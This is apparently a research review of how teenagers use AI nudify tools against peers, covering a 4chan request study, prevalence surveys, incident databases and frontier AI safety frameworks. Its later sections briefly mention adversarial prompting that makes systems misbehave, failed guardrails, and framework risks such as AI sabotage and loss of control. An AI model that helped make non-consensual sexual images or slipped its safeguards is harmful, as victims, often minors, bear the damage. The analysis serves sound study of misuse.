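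On 4chan, people request sexual fakes for free. A typical requester posts an ordinary photo of someone and describes the fake he wants, and a user with the necessary software may reply with the result. Cui and colleagues collected 80,366 posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a section of the forum devoted to adult requests. They used automated classifiers to identify 24,105 sexual fakes, about a third of which were videos. They also counted 16,876 requests, three-quarters of which were for fakes of people who were not celebrities.

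The researchers could match only 22.6 percent of the requests to an answer. The true rate is probably higher, because they relied on face recognition, which misses unclear faces. Still, help from skilled volunteers appears to be harder to get than help from a nudify site, because volunteers have limited time and can choose whom to help, while a site will serve anyone who pays.

People who fulfilled requests often set terms. Cui and colleagues identified 61 active providers, meaning users with a consistent name who had posted at least five fakes. The busiest made 780. Six of the top ten had opened threads with their own rules. Some providers refused to make fakes of celebrities or favored requesters who gave the target's name and explained how they knew her. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, which could help some requesters learn to make fakes themselves.

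The 61 named providers made only about a fifth of the fakes. The rest came from anonymous or less active posters, and there is no way to tell whether these were a few more enthusiasts or a large crowd. However, the study presents the 61 as the people who keep the community going, and requests rose when the busiest one opened a thread. Banning the 61 might therefore remove much of the supply or only a little.

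The finding that most fakes (55.8 percent) depicted non-celebrities also has limits. The figure is a share of items, not people. The classifier that separated celebrities from others was right on 88 of 100 test images. It also required a second check before labeling anyone a celebrity, so it may have counted some minor public figures as ordinary people. One of the earlier studies that reported much lower figures examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets.

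Even a perfect count of the fakes on 4chan would be a poor guide to schools. The forum's users chose to visit a site with a reputation for abuse, and most are anonymous, so nobody can check their ages or whether they know the people in the photos. Fakes of non-celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared, and the women in them may never have found out. In a school, a fake usually spreads among people who recognize the victim, and she often learns of it quickly. The forum also overrepresents people who need a stranger's help, because a boy with a working app on his phone has no reason to ask for any and would not appear in the data.

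## How many young people make or suffer fake nude images

Depending on the survey, between 2 and 55 percent of young people have made a fake nude image. Most of this range comes from differences in what researchers asked and whom they surveyed. Allowing for those differences, a defensible estimate is that 1 to 5 percent of American teenagers have made one of someone they know. About 5 percent know of an AI-made sexual image of themselves.

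Four American surveys supply most of the evidence. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about their own experience. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) analyzes a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties nonprofit, that asked high school students what they had heard about at their schools. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) covers all AI-made sexual content, including pictures of people who do not exist. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) asked teenagers about nudify tools and other image generators.

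| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | September–October 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Have you made a deepfake nude of someone else? | 2% (1% of those under 18) |
| Thorn | Same | Same | To your knowledge, has anyone made one of you? | 6% |
| Laird and colleagues | July–August 2024 | 1,316 high school students | Have you heard of a sexual deepfake of someone tied to your school in 2023–24? | 15% |
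| Common Sense Media | November–December 2025 | 1,314 people aged 13–17 | Have you created AI nudes or sexual content, of anyone? | 8% |
| Steel | January 2025 | 557 people aged 13–17 | Have you made an image with a nudify tool? | 55% |
| Steel | Same | Same | Has someone made such an image of you without your permission? | 36% |

(The questions are paraphrased.) When the center polled students again the following year, 12 percent had heard of a sexual deepfake (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, *Hand in Hand*, 2025, cited by Common Sense Media). It polled about 1,000 students (KUNR, *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship*, 2025). Chance could just about produce a three-point drop between samples of this size, so the drop is weak evidence of a decline, but it is evidence against a sharp rise over that year.

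### Why the figures for makers differ so much

The 55 percent figure mostly refers to teenagers who used a nudify tool on a picture of themselves, as Steel explains in the body of the article. They may have been unwise, and the result may be illegal, but they did not act against anyone else. This distinction is easy to miss because the article's abstract and The Jerusalem Post's account both leave it out. Steel asked separately about images of peers made without permission, which boys reported more often than girls.

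Common Sense Media's 8 percent is based on a very broad definition. It counts anyone who had used AI to make sexual content, including pictures of people in revealing clothes, even if the content showed a cartoon character, a singer or an invented stranger. The survey asked the 231 teenagers who had made such content, or knew someone who had, whom it showed. They could choose more than one answer. About half (51 percent) chose fictional characters, 36 percent chose peers, friends or other people they knew, 27 percent chose current or former partners, and 22 percent chose the makers themselves.

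Some widely quoted figures count people who know a maker rather than makers. In Thorn's survey, 1 percent of those under 18 had made a deepfake nude of someone else, but 7 percent knew a person who had made one of a minor while under 18. Dozens of acquaintances may truthfully report the same boy, and people report other people's misdeeds more readily than their own. An earlier Thorn survey, from 2023, counted children who only believed this had happened. Of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, 11 percent believed friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children. Common Sense Media later described these children as "personally knowing someone" who had done it, although they could have based their belief on a rumor.

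Recruitment probably doesn't explain much of why Steel's figure for makers is about seven times Common Sense Media's, since both relied on opt-in panels and parental consent. It may still have skewed Steel's sample. Steel filled quotas from a commercial panel, a pool of people who take surveys for rewards, instead of drawing teenagers at random. Parents could read every question before deciding whether to consent, and 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed, or about 11 percent. Steel acknowledges that the families who refused may differ from those who accepted. For instance, strict parents may have been more likely to refuse, which would leave too many teenagers from permissive homes.

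More worryingly, many of the people who agreed to take Steel's survey were evidently not who the panel company thought they were. Of the 936 people who agreed, the survey excluded 264 for giving an age outside the range of 13 to 17, even though the company had selected them as suitable. This check could not catch an adult who claimed to be 15.

Steel's results are also hard to reconcile with research on real images. In the survey, 44 percent of teenagers said they had shared a nudified picture of themselves. Only 13 percent of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had ever shared a real sexual photo or video of themselves, and Steel cites a review of earlier studies that put the figure at 14.8 percent. Some teenagers may consider a fake safer to send than a real image, but it would be surprising if three times as many had sent one. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of apps for trying on clothes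 or changing body shape, since Steel described nudify tools to them as software that shows what people might look like without clothing. Others may have answered carelessly.

The same doubt applies to the finding that 36 percent had been victims. Thorn's comparable figure was 6 percent, and its survey ended three months before Steel's began, so the spread of the tools cannot explain a sixfold difference. Steel's is the only one of the four surveys to appear in a scientific journal, and its questions were more detailed than the others'. However, its percentages should not serve as estimates for American teenagers in general until another team gets similar results.

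Thorn's figure for makers may be too low. Making such an image of a classmate can be a serious crime, and the respondents under 18 were recruited through their parents, so some makers probably said no. But the figure could also be too high. The 2 percent is only 24 people, and if 12 of them said yes as a joke, the true figure would be half as large. Any survey of rare behavior has this problem, because far more people in the sample could give a false yes than a true one.

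### Which figure answers which question

Thorn's study is the best starting point for estimating how many teenagers make fake nudes of other people, because it is the only one of the four whose main figure for makers is about images of "someone else." It gives a lower bound of about 1 percent of people under 18.

Common Sense Media's figures give a rough upper bound. If the AI sexual content made by 8 percent of teenagers showed the same mix of people that a larger group of 231 reported, about 3 percent of all teenagers have made it of a peer or friend (8 percent × 36 percent). Including content that showed partners or the makers themselves raises this to 5 percent (8 percent × 63 percent). The calculation is rough because the 231 were often describing what somebody else had made. The survey also did not ask whether the person shown had agreed, so 5 percent is probably too high for non-consensual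 images. But Common Sense Media did its fieldwork a year after Thorn, so part of the gap between their estimates could be real growth.

A range of 1 to 5 percent would mean between about 150,000 and 770,000 makers among the 15.3 million students in American public high schools. That is far more than the number of cases in any incident database, and it is the nearest thing available to an estimate of participation. The surveys counted people who had made an image, not those who had tried to, but the two numbers should be close because the tools are so easy to use.

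Thorn's 6 percent is again the best figure for victims, and it was the same for those under 18 as for the whole sample. Of the 586 teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey who had seen sexual content they believed AI had made, 11 percent had seen some that showed themselves. That is about 5 percent of everyone surveyed, close to Thorn's figure, though a few of these teenagers had probably made the content themselves.

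Neither survey can count victims who never found out, and more than a quarter of Thorn's 24 makers said they had shown the image to nobody. The 6 percent also includes people targeted by strangers, for example in sextortion schemes, so it doesn't measure only peer misuse. Victims outnumber makers, which makes sense because one boy can use the photographs of many girls, as allegedly happened at Westfield.

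Surprisingly, 10 percent of boys aged 13 and 14 told Thorn that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, compared with 4 percent of girls that age. Among those aged 18 to 20, the figures were 6 percent for men and 10 percent for women. The figure for younger boys represents about 15 people, and Thorn says it needs further investigation. It may reflect joking among friends, extortion or careless answers. Respondents who said they had made deepfake nudes mostly described images of girls and women (74 percent).

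The Center for Democracy & Technology instead measured how many students had heard of such an incident at their school. Laird and colleagues calculate that 15 percent corresponds to 2.3 million students. This is not a count of the students who appeared in the images, and the number of incidents behind it could be large or small. A single image can become known to everyone in a school of 2,000, while ten images shared in small group chats may reach fewer than a hundred students in total.

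This survey is nonetheless the best evidence that the people responsible are usually peers. Among students who had heard of a sexual deepfake, 74 percent said a student had shared it and 79 percent said it showed a student. Most of the rest were unsure. Among teachers who had heard of one at their school, only 58 percent said it showed a student, and 43 percent said it showed a teacher, administrator or other member of staff.

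The survey also covered non-sexual deepfakes. Slightly more students (18 percent) had heard of one that showed someone from their school in an offensive or damaging way, such as making racist statements or committing a crime. The fake recordings of school principals in New York and Maryland are examples. News reports and legislation concentrate on nude images, with good reason, but students seem to come across non-sexual deepfakes at least as often.

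Real images remain more common than fake ones. In the same survey, 31 percent of students had heard of someone sharing a real intimate image without consent, twice the figure for sexual deepfakes. The Los Angeles Times' *More than 1 in 10 students say they know of peers* (2024) reports that almost a quarter of teenagers in an earlier Thorn survey had been sent or shown a real nude of a peer without that person's knowledge. The share was 29 percent in both 2019 and 2022, so the sharing of real nudes may have become slightly less common while fake ones appeared.

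### Evidence from outside the United States

The most recent international data come from *Why AI literacy is the new safety imperative*, published in August 2026 by Snap, the company that runs Snapchat. In May, Snap surveyed 9,005 people, including both young people and parents, in Australia, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among those aged 13 to 24, 30 percent said they had created a deepfake of someone else.

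This number covers deepfakes of every kind, so it is not comparable with the American ones. Most makers said they did it for fun, creativity or entertainment, but 35 percent gave at least one hostile motive, such as making someone look bad, retaliating or teasing. That is about one in ten of all the young people surveyed. This figure is the closest any survey has come to measuring all peer misuse, not only the sexual kind. Of all makers, 53 percent said the deepfake had led to "drama" or "conflict" among people they knew.

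Snap describes the deepfakes as involving respondents' peers, but "someone else" could also mean a politician or a football player. The company has released no breakdown by country and does not plan to publish the full results until February 2027. It also runs one of the apps on which young people share such images, and it uses the findings to argue for teaching AI literacy.

There is not yet a good estimate, for any country other than the United States, of how many teenagers make fake nudes of people they know. In 2024, 14 percent of British children under 16 had come across an AI-made sexual image or video in the previous year, according to figures from the regulator Ofcom that Steel cites, but those images could have shown anyone. In the Netherlands, The Jerusalem Post reports, the foundation Offlimits cited more than 250 reports in a year of manipulated and AI-generated nude images, nearly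 five times as many as before. Reports to a helpline can rise because abuse has increased or because more people have heard of the helpline.

### How makers found the tools, and why they used them

Only Thorn has asked young people in any detail how they made fake nude images. It had 24 such respondents, so each accounts for about four percentage points. The results are closer to a set of interviews than to a poll, and Thorn calls them directional.

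About seven in ten had learned of the tools through social media, and about half through a search engine. A quarter had received a link from someone. Seven in ten had downloaded the app they used from their phone's app store, and three in ten had not needed to download anything. These answers agree with the audits of app stores and advertisements, and nothing in them suggests that people searched hidden parts of the internet.

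Some of the makers named ordinary photo editors and image-sharing sites among the technologies they had used, so a few of the 24 may have made their images largely by hand or combined several programs. Thorn's question mentioned "technology" but not AI, so even the 2 percent does not measure only AI misuse.

Thorn lists sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends as motives. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him, a 15-year-old boy was curious to see what the result would look like, and an 18-year-old woman wrote, "Because I was dared to." Several of these motives are weak, and someone acting on a dare or out of idle curiosity might well not have bothered if making the image had taken an afternoon's work. However, 24 people are too few to show how often this is true.

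Around two-thirds of the makers had shared what they made. Three in ten had shown it to people at their school, and about a quarter had sent it to the person depicted. Sixty-two percent had depicted an adult at least once, and about a third had depicted a minor. Makers were as old as 20, so an "adult" could be a fellow student. Thorn did not ask whether the makers knew the people in their images, so we can't tell how many of the 24 makers committed peer misuse in the strict sense.

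Teenagers in Common Sense Media's interviews and focus groups also said the tools were easy to use. One 17-year-old boy said there were no "hurdles or anything you have to jump over." Among teenagers who had shared AI sexual content or knew someone who had, the usual channels were disappearing posts on social media (55 percent), private group chats (48 percent) and direct messages (45 percent). More than a third said people had shared it in person at school, and outsiders can see very little of any of this sharing.

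A minority of young people see nothing wrong, or at least nothing illegal, in making fake nudes. One in five teenagers told Thorn that it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of another minor. In Common Sense Media's survey, 23 percent of those who had seen AI sexual content agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt."

### Harm to the people depicted

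In Thorn's survey, 84 percent of young people said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown. They most often cited the emotional effect, damage to the person's reputation and the likelihood that viewers would believe the image. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 83 percent of students agreed that sharing a fake intimate image is as damaging as sharing a real one.

Most of the people who hold these opinions have never been victims, but their views are relevant because much of the injury depends on how classmates react. A 15-year-old girl told Thorn that victims of a fake "have no way to prove that" it isn't real. A 16-year-old girl disagreed and said the panic ends once everyone knows the image is fake. Thorn asked those who doubted the harm what would change their minds, and the most common answer, at 40 percent, was viewers believing the picture was real. If they are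 right, tools that make more convincing fakes make the harm worse as well as easier to cause.

Evidence from victims points to serious and sometimes lasting effects. Common Sense Media, citing a 2025 report by the Children's Commissioner for England, lists anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. Steel cites earlier research in which victims worried in public about who might have seen the images, avoided social media and felt powerless. Common Sense Media also describes a girl in Louisiana whose middle school expelled her for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making nude images of her and her friends.

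Accounts like these show that the harm can be severe, but not how often it is. Victims who speak to researchers or journalists may be those who suffered most, though some who suffered badly may be unable to talk about it. None of the four American surveys compared victims' mental health with that of similar teenagers or followed victims over time. Someone who was already being bullied may also be more likely to become a target, in which case some of the distress would predate the image. Steel calls for long-term studies. Without them, there is no reliable estimate of the average harm per success, the third term in the formula for expected harm.

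The possibility of becoming a victim also affects people whom nobody has targeted. In Common Sense Media's survey, two-thirds of teenagers (71 percent of girls and 62 percent of boys) were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a deepfake without their consent. Of those who worried, 30 percent had made their accounts private, 23 percent posted pictures of themselves less often and 14 percent had stopped posting them. Those who had stopped make up about 9 percent of all teenagers, more than the share who say that someone has made a fake nude of them. A count of victims leaves out this harm, though some parents would see nothing wrong with more cautious posting.

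Victims tell adults less often than other young people expect they would themselves. Of the non-victims in Thorn's survey, 62 percent thought they would tell a parent or trusted relative, 53 percent the police and 42 percent their school. Of the 82 victims, 34 percent had told a parent or trusted relative, 21 percent the police and 23 percent their school. Victims' most common response was to block the person online, which 48 percent did. Snap found in 2026 that 81 percent of under-18s said they would talk to someone about a sexual deepfake of themselves, but this too was a prediction. If Thorn's small group of victims is typical, more than half of victims tell neither their school nor the police, and journalists are unlikely to hear of their cases.

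## What incident databases show and miss

Researchers who study how AI harms people rely mainly on three public collections of cases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and a monitor run by the OECD. Nearly all the cases come from published reports, so the collections are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens but weak evidence of how often, especially when victims tell neither their school nor the police.

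### What counts as one incident

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask about each submission: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether anyone was harmed or nearly harmed, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true.

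Editors judge AI's causal role by asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A fake nude image of a classmate easily qualifies, but a malicious letter about a colleague may not, because the sender could have written it without AI. The database therefore probably captures fake images better than chatbot-written harassment.

Editors of the AI Incident Database record twenty articles about the same case at a school as one incident with twenty reports. If police later identify more victims or a family sues, the editors add the new documents to the same incident. In September 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents supported by more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

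Editors have some discretion over the incident count. When the same AI system causes a similar harm in a similar way somewhere else, they can file the new event as a "variant" of the earlier incident or give it its own incident number. Cases at two schools where boys used the same app could therefore count as one incident or two.

The AIAAIC repository also relies on people to submit and review cases. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition excludes cases that a school keeps quiet, and months of low-level harassment fit it poorly because they aren't sudden.

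The OECD monitor is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, which caused actual harm; hazards, which could plausibly have caused harm; and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with the most similar existing ones and merges any that match. Even so, the OECD warns that articles published more than four days after the first coverage are likely to be recorded as a separate event. A case that moves slowly through the courts could therefore produce several entries in the monitor but only one in the AI Incident Database.

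Totals from the different collections are therefore not comparable. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor adds each day, about 10 and about 30. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would collect 750 in only two and a half months.

### What the counts of misuse found

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was an early paper to conclude that most AI misuse exploits easily accessible features and takes minimal technical expertise. The researchers gathered 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites, supplemented by keyword searches. In nearly nine in ten cases, someone had used an AI system for what it was built to do, such as imitating a voice or generating a picture. The rest were attacks on AI systems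 themselves, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks in the real world, though they suspect that others went unreported.

This finding concerns the AI features, not the person's other abilities. A government that runs a network of fake accounts may use an ordinary text generator, but it also needs staff, planning and money. The cases included election campaigns, online sellers of mass-produced books and criminals who impersonated executives, and few of these people resemble a boy who misuses a classmate's photo.

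Peer misuse was probably a small part of the collection. Marchal and colleagues counted each tactic by the goal it served, which gave 249 entries because some cases involved several tactics. Of these, 66 were for shaping public opinion, 51 for making money, 45 for scams and only 16 for harassment. Twelve of the harassment entries were sexual images of adults or children. The harassment cases included fake nudes of high school students and the Carmel students' fake video of a principal, but also attacks on journalists and celebrities.

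Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, worked from a larger collection, combining the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and keeping the 499 incidents that involved generative AI. They left out the OECD monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers then recorded who was harmed in each incident and what had gone wrong. An incident could have more than one cause, or "failure mode."

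| Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 |
| False statements presented as fact | 56 |
| System misbehaved under adversarial prompting | 19 |
| Safety guardrail failed or caused a new problem | 13 |

The table leaves out eight less relevant or less common failure modes. Malicious use was the most common, at about 40 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues' lower figure of 22 percent for the AI Incident Database covered all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars and recommendation systems, which few people use to harm others deliberately.

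Most of the 499 incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Li and colleagues infer that testing a model's abilities mainly protects its users, and that protecting everyone else requires attention to how people use the model. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that most harm fell on the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, but method could also explain part of it, because the earlier researchers had language models classify the incidents.

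The 13 recorded guardrail failures do not show that guardrails nearly always work, because news stories about fake nudes seldom mention whether the app first refused to make them. Many tools also had no effective guardrail, and every nudify tool that Li and colleagues could identify was built on an openly released model. They also suspect that companies do not disclose guardrail problems.

The count of 19 cases of adversarial prompting, in which someone words a request to make the system misbehave, is no more reliable. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the same team about these failure modes, dropped this one because it overlapped with malicious use and guardrail failure. The two low figures are consistent with the view that misusers rarely need to defeat a safeguard, but they would be about as low if misusers often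 did so and reporters never found out.

Neither study recorded whether the user knew the victim, so the 198 cases of malicious use cannot be treated as a count or estimate of peer misuse. The relationship is also hard to find in the AI Incident Database. Its core fields list the system, its developer, whoever used it and whoever it harmed, but not how the user and the victim are connected.

Both studies are also becoming outdated. Most systems in the 2024 study accepted only text as input, and Marchal and colleagues expected models that accept images to bring new patterns of misuse. The wave of altered photos on X in late 2025 was one such pattern.

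### Counting the school cases

When incident records don't give the relationship between the user and the victim, one option is to count only cases in schools, where the two usually know each other. Yu and colleagues used a related filter in their study of young people, searching the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository for words such as "teen" and "student." They found 781 incidents, read them by hand, and kept the 261 that concerned risks to young people. Of these, 153 involved generative AI. They noted whether the perpetrators and victims were young, but many of the 153 incidents don't involve misuse by peers, such as those in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

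The most recent count of school cases comes from journalists at Indicator and *WIRED*, who in 2026 published a map of 88 cases in which someone had used AI to "undress" girls and young women at a school. The cases came from 28 countries and affected more than 640 children. According to *WIRED*'s article, which the Barrington Hills Observer reprinted, the cases date from 2023 onward and the accused are most often high school boys.

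The journalists built the map from published articles, many of which do not give the number of victims, so 640 is a minimum. Indicator also left out university students, teachers and local officials to make the cases easier to compare, although a student or colleague might target them too. The map also omits fakes that are not sexual. Indicator cites a UNICEF estimate that sexual deepfakes have victimized as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries, almost 1,900 times the number on the map, but that estimate is not limited to images made by schoolmates.

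Asking victims directly can turn up cases that journalists miss. Encode, an American advocacy group, runs a similar map of the United States that combines news reports with an anonymous form. *Digital Exploitation* (He and Billen, 2025) reports that many victims fear retaliation or further exposure if they come forward, and that anonymous reporting tools in South Korea uncovered more than 500 cases of AI-enabled sexual abuse. That is several times as many cases as the press-based map of schools found worldwide, but the Korean figure is not confined to schools, and anonymous reports are harder to check.

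### How cases stay out of the record

Journalists choose stories that will interest readers, and Li and colleagues think deepfakes may be overreported because they are sensational and easy to understand. Their share of recorded misuse can be too high even if a database misses most deepfake cases. Suppose newspapers cover one in 100 cases of fake nudes at schools and one in 1,000 cases of chatbot-written harassment. A database built from newspapers would miss nearly all of both, but it would make fake nudes look ten times as common, relative to harassment, as they are.

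Some cases are never reported outside the school. A researcher writing in Scientific American describes officials in a Seattle suburb who decided, despite students' complaints, that the images did not merit a police report because they were fake. Victims also have reasons not to tell the school. At Westfield, according to He and Billen, the school announced the victims' names over the intercom.

The case at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania might also never have become public. In 2023 and 2024, two boys who were then 14 made about 350 fake sexual images of girls. Scolforo (2026) reports in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* that they took the girls' faces from yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and video calls. One victim's mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that she had warned the school she would call the police if it did not. Police had a warrant for a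 student's iPhone by the summer of 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported on the investigation that November. The scandal led to a student protest and the departure of the school's leaders.

Much of what the public knows about the boys' conduct comes from juvenile court hearings, which Pennsylvania usually closes to help young offenders reform. These hearings were open because the charges would have been felonies for an adult, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*. In March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of making child sexual abuse material, along with other offenses. The judge gave them six months' probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $12,000 toward victims' counseling. If they stay out of trouble, the court can expunge the case after two years.

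At the hearing, girls described anxiety attacks, trouble concentrating on schoolwork and fear that the images would resurface. One said that girls had confided in a defendant before they knew he was involved, and that he had offered them sympathy. Reporters would not have heard any of this if the court had been closed, as it might have been if the charge had been less serious.

Even this well-documented case leaves gaps. News From The States describes the victims as 48 students at the school and a dozen other acquaintances, so the boys knew their targets. But at sentencing, a lawyer for at least ten victims still expected the legal process to establish which platforms the boys had used. Without that information, nobody can confirm that they used an ordinary consumer product, which the definition of low-skill peer misuse requires.

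Databases also omit most prevented attacks. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only if something outside the AI system stopped the harm. A voice-cloning scam qualifies if a bank employee halts the victim's transfer, but an attempt blocked by the system's own safeguards usually does not. If an image editor refused a thousand requests to undress classmates, the database would record nothing, just as if nobody had tried to misuse it. The database therefore cannot be used to measure how much harm safeguards prevent.

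The database's incidents also exclude attacks that are not yet possible, because a risk has to turn into actual or near harm before it qualifies. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls this definition "eventy." Editors file other warnings separately as "issues." The OECD monitor includes hazards, but only those that appear in the news.

The absence of recorded catastrophes is weak evidence that one is unlikely. If an AI-assisted attack with mass casualties had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through four years without one would still be about 66 percent (0.9⁴). Four years is ample time for frequent harms to appear, so their absence would be stronger evidence that they are rare.

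### Incidents, victims or severity

The number of known victims at Lancaster grew as the investigation went on, so a researcher's total depends on which article they read. The mother who pressed the school initially heard of about ten other girls. By December 2024, police had identified 60 victims, one of them an adult, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Yu and colleagues, writing early in 2025, mention a single boy and nearly 50 classmates. Scolforo, reporting on the sentencing, put the figure at at least 59 girls under 18, plus other unidentified victims.

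None of this affects a count of incidents, because Lancaster is one incident whether it had ten victims or 60. The case at Radnor High School, also in Pennsylvania, is one incident too, and 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* reports that five girls were targets there. The gap between incidents and victims could be much wider in other cases. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, the company behind Grok, over sexual images that they say its tools made from their photos. An editor could reasonably file the suit as a single incident, although the teenagers want to represent what it describes as thousands of people victimized as minors.

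Three measures are possible, and each includes something the previous one leaves out:

- number of incidents
- number of victims = incidents × average victims per incident
- total harm = victims × average severity per victim

The table applies them to an imaginary database with ten records. Two are the real school cases at Lancaster and Radnor, with 60 and 5 victims. Five are scams that each cheated one person, and three are fake recordings that each defamed one politician. The severity score uses invented weights of 1 point for each school or scam victim and 30 points for each political fake, on the assumption that it also misleads voters.

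| Harm | Incidents | Direct victims | Total harm in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes at school | 2 | 65 | 65 |
| Scams | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| Fake political recordings | 3 | 3 | **90** |

Scams rank first by incidents, fake nudes by victims and political fakes by total harm. The harm ranking depends entirely on the weights, and people could reasonably disagree about those. Political fakes rank first only if each one does more than about 22 times as much harm as a fake nude does to one girl (65 ÷ 3). Scams would overtake fake nudes if each did more than 13 times as much harm (65 ÷ 5).

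Ranking incidents by money lost gives yet another order. In one case Marchal and colleagues collected, criminals used AI to impersonate a finance worker's coworkers on a video call and obtained $25 million. That is more than a thousand times what the Lancaster court ordered the boys to pay, yet the company was the only direct victim. Restitution for counseling is also a poor measure of the harm to 60 girls, one of whom told the court she had needed trauma therapy "to even walk around my neighborhood."

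The databases cannot show which severity weights are right. When a report did not make clear whether any harm had occurred, Li and colleagues coded the incident as though the worst plausible outcome had happened. This coding is sensible for classifying kinds of harm, but it does not measure how badly anyone was hurt.

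## Which misusers safety frameworks provide for

AI developers apply their frontier safety frameworks only to harms above a certain severity, and fake nude images of classmates fall well below it. Unskilled people appear in these documents mostly as novices who might build a weapon with a model's help. Companies deal with peer misuse under other rules, which have less power to delay a model's release.

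### What the frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest threshold, counting a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure but uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, addresses "severe" risks, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* addresses "severe, large-scale outcomes."

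California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both. The framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, which is much lower than the threshold OpenAI set for itself. SB 53 also counts serious injuries toward the 50.

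| Document | Harms covered | Severity | Least capable actor described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Existential threats or destabilized global systems | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
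| Google, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe," with no figure | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | "Severe, large-scale," with no figure | Small groups with low or moderate skill |
| SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised AI; loss of control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion, in one incident | None in particular |
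| EU code | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | "Systemic," with no figure | Anyone for whom AI lowers the barriers to an attack |

The descriptions of actors in Google's and Meta's frameworks come from Zhang, who collected every such phrase in twelve companies' frameworks in April 2026. Zhang used the previous version of Google's framework. The four risks named in the EU code are a minimum, and companies are to look for others too.

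xAI also has a framework. It is one of the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, which lists thresholds for severe risk among the features the policies share. But Zhang found no description of a likely misuser in the parts of xAI's December 2025 version that deal with weapons and cyberattacks. At about that time, users of X were turning xAI's assistant, Grok, on other people's photos.

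### The novice in the frameworks

Some AI developers consider misuse by people who are not experts. Eight of the twelve companies in Zhang's survey describe at least one possible attacker, and all eight include someone who lacks either expertise or resources. The other four describe no attackers. Amazon's framework refers to "a non-subject matter expert," and that of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft considers how much a model could improve a low-skilled hacker's abilities.

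In some frameworks, help to novices also determines when the rules begin to apply. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. Only the next threshold, "Critical," concerns experts. A model reaches it when it could help them develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic similarly distinguishes people with basic technical backgrounds, who might produce known weapons, from well-funded teams that might develop new ones.

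This emphasis makes sense for weapons, where much of the public's protection comes from attackers' lack of skill. But even the less expert attackers in these documents can be quite skilled. The cyber section of a framework by Magic, a company that makes AI for programming, uses the example of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing.

The frameworks therefore cover unskilled people but leave out harms that are personal, numerous and small in each case.

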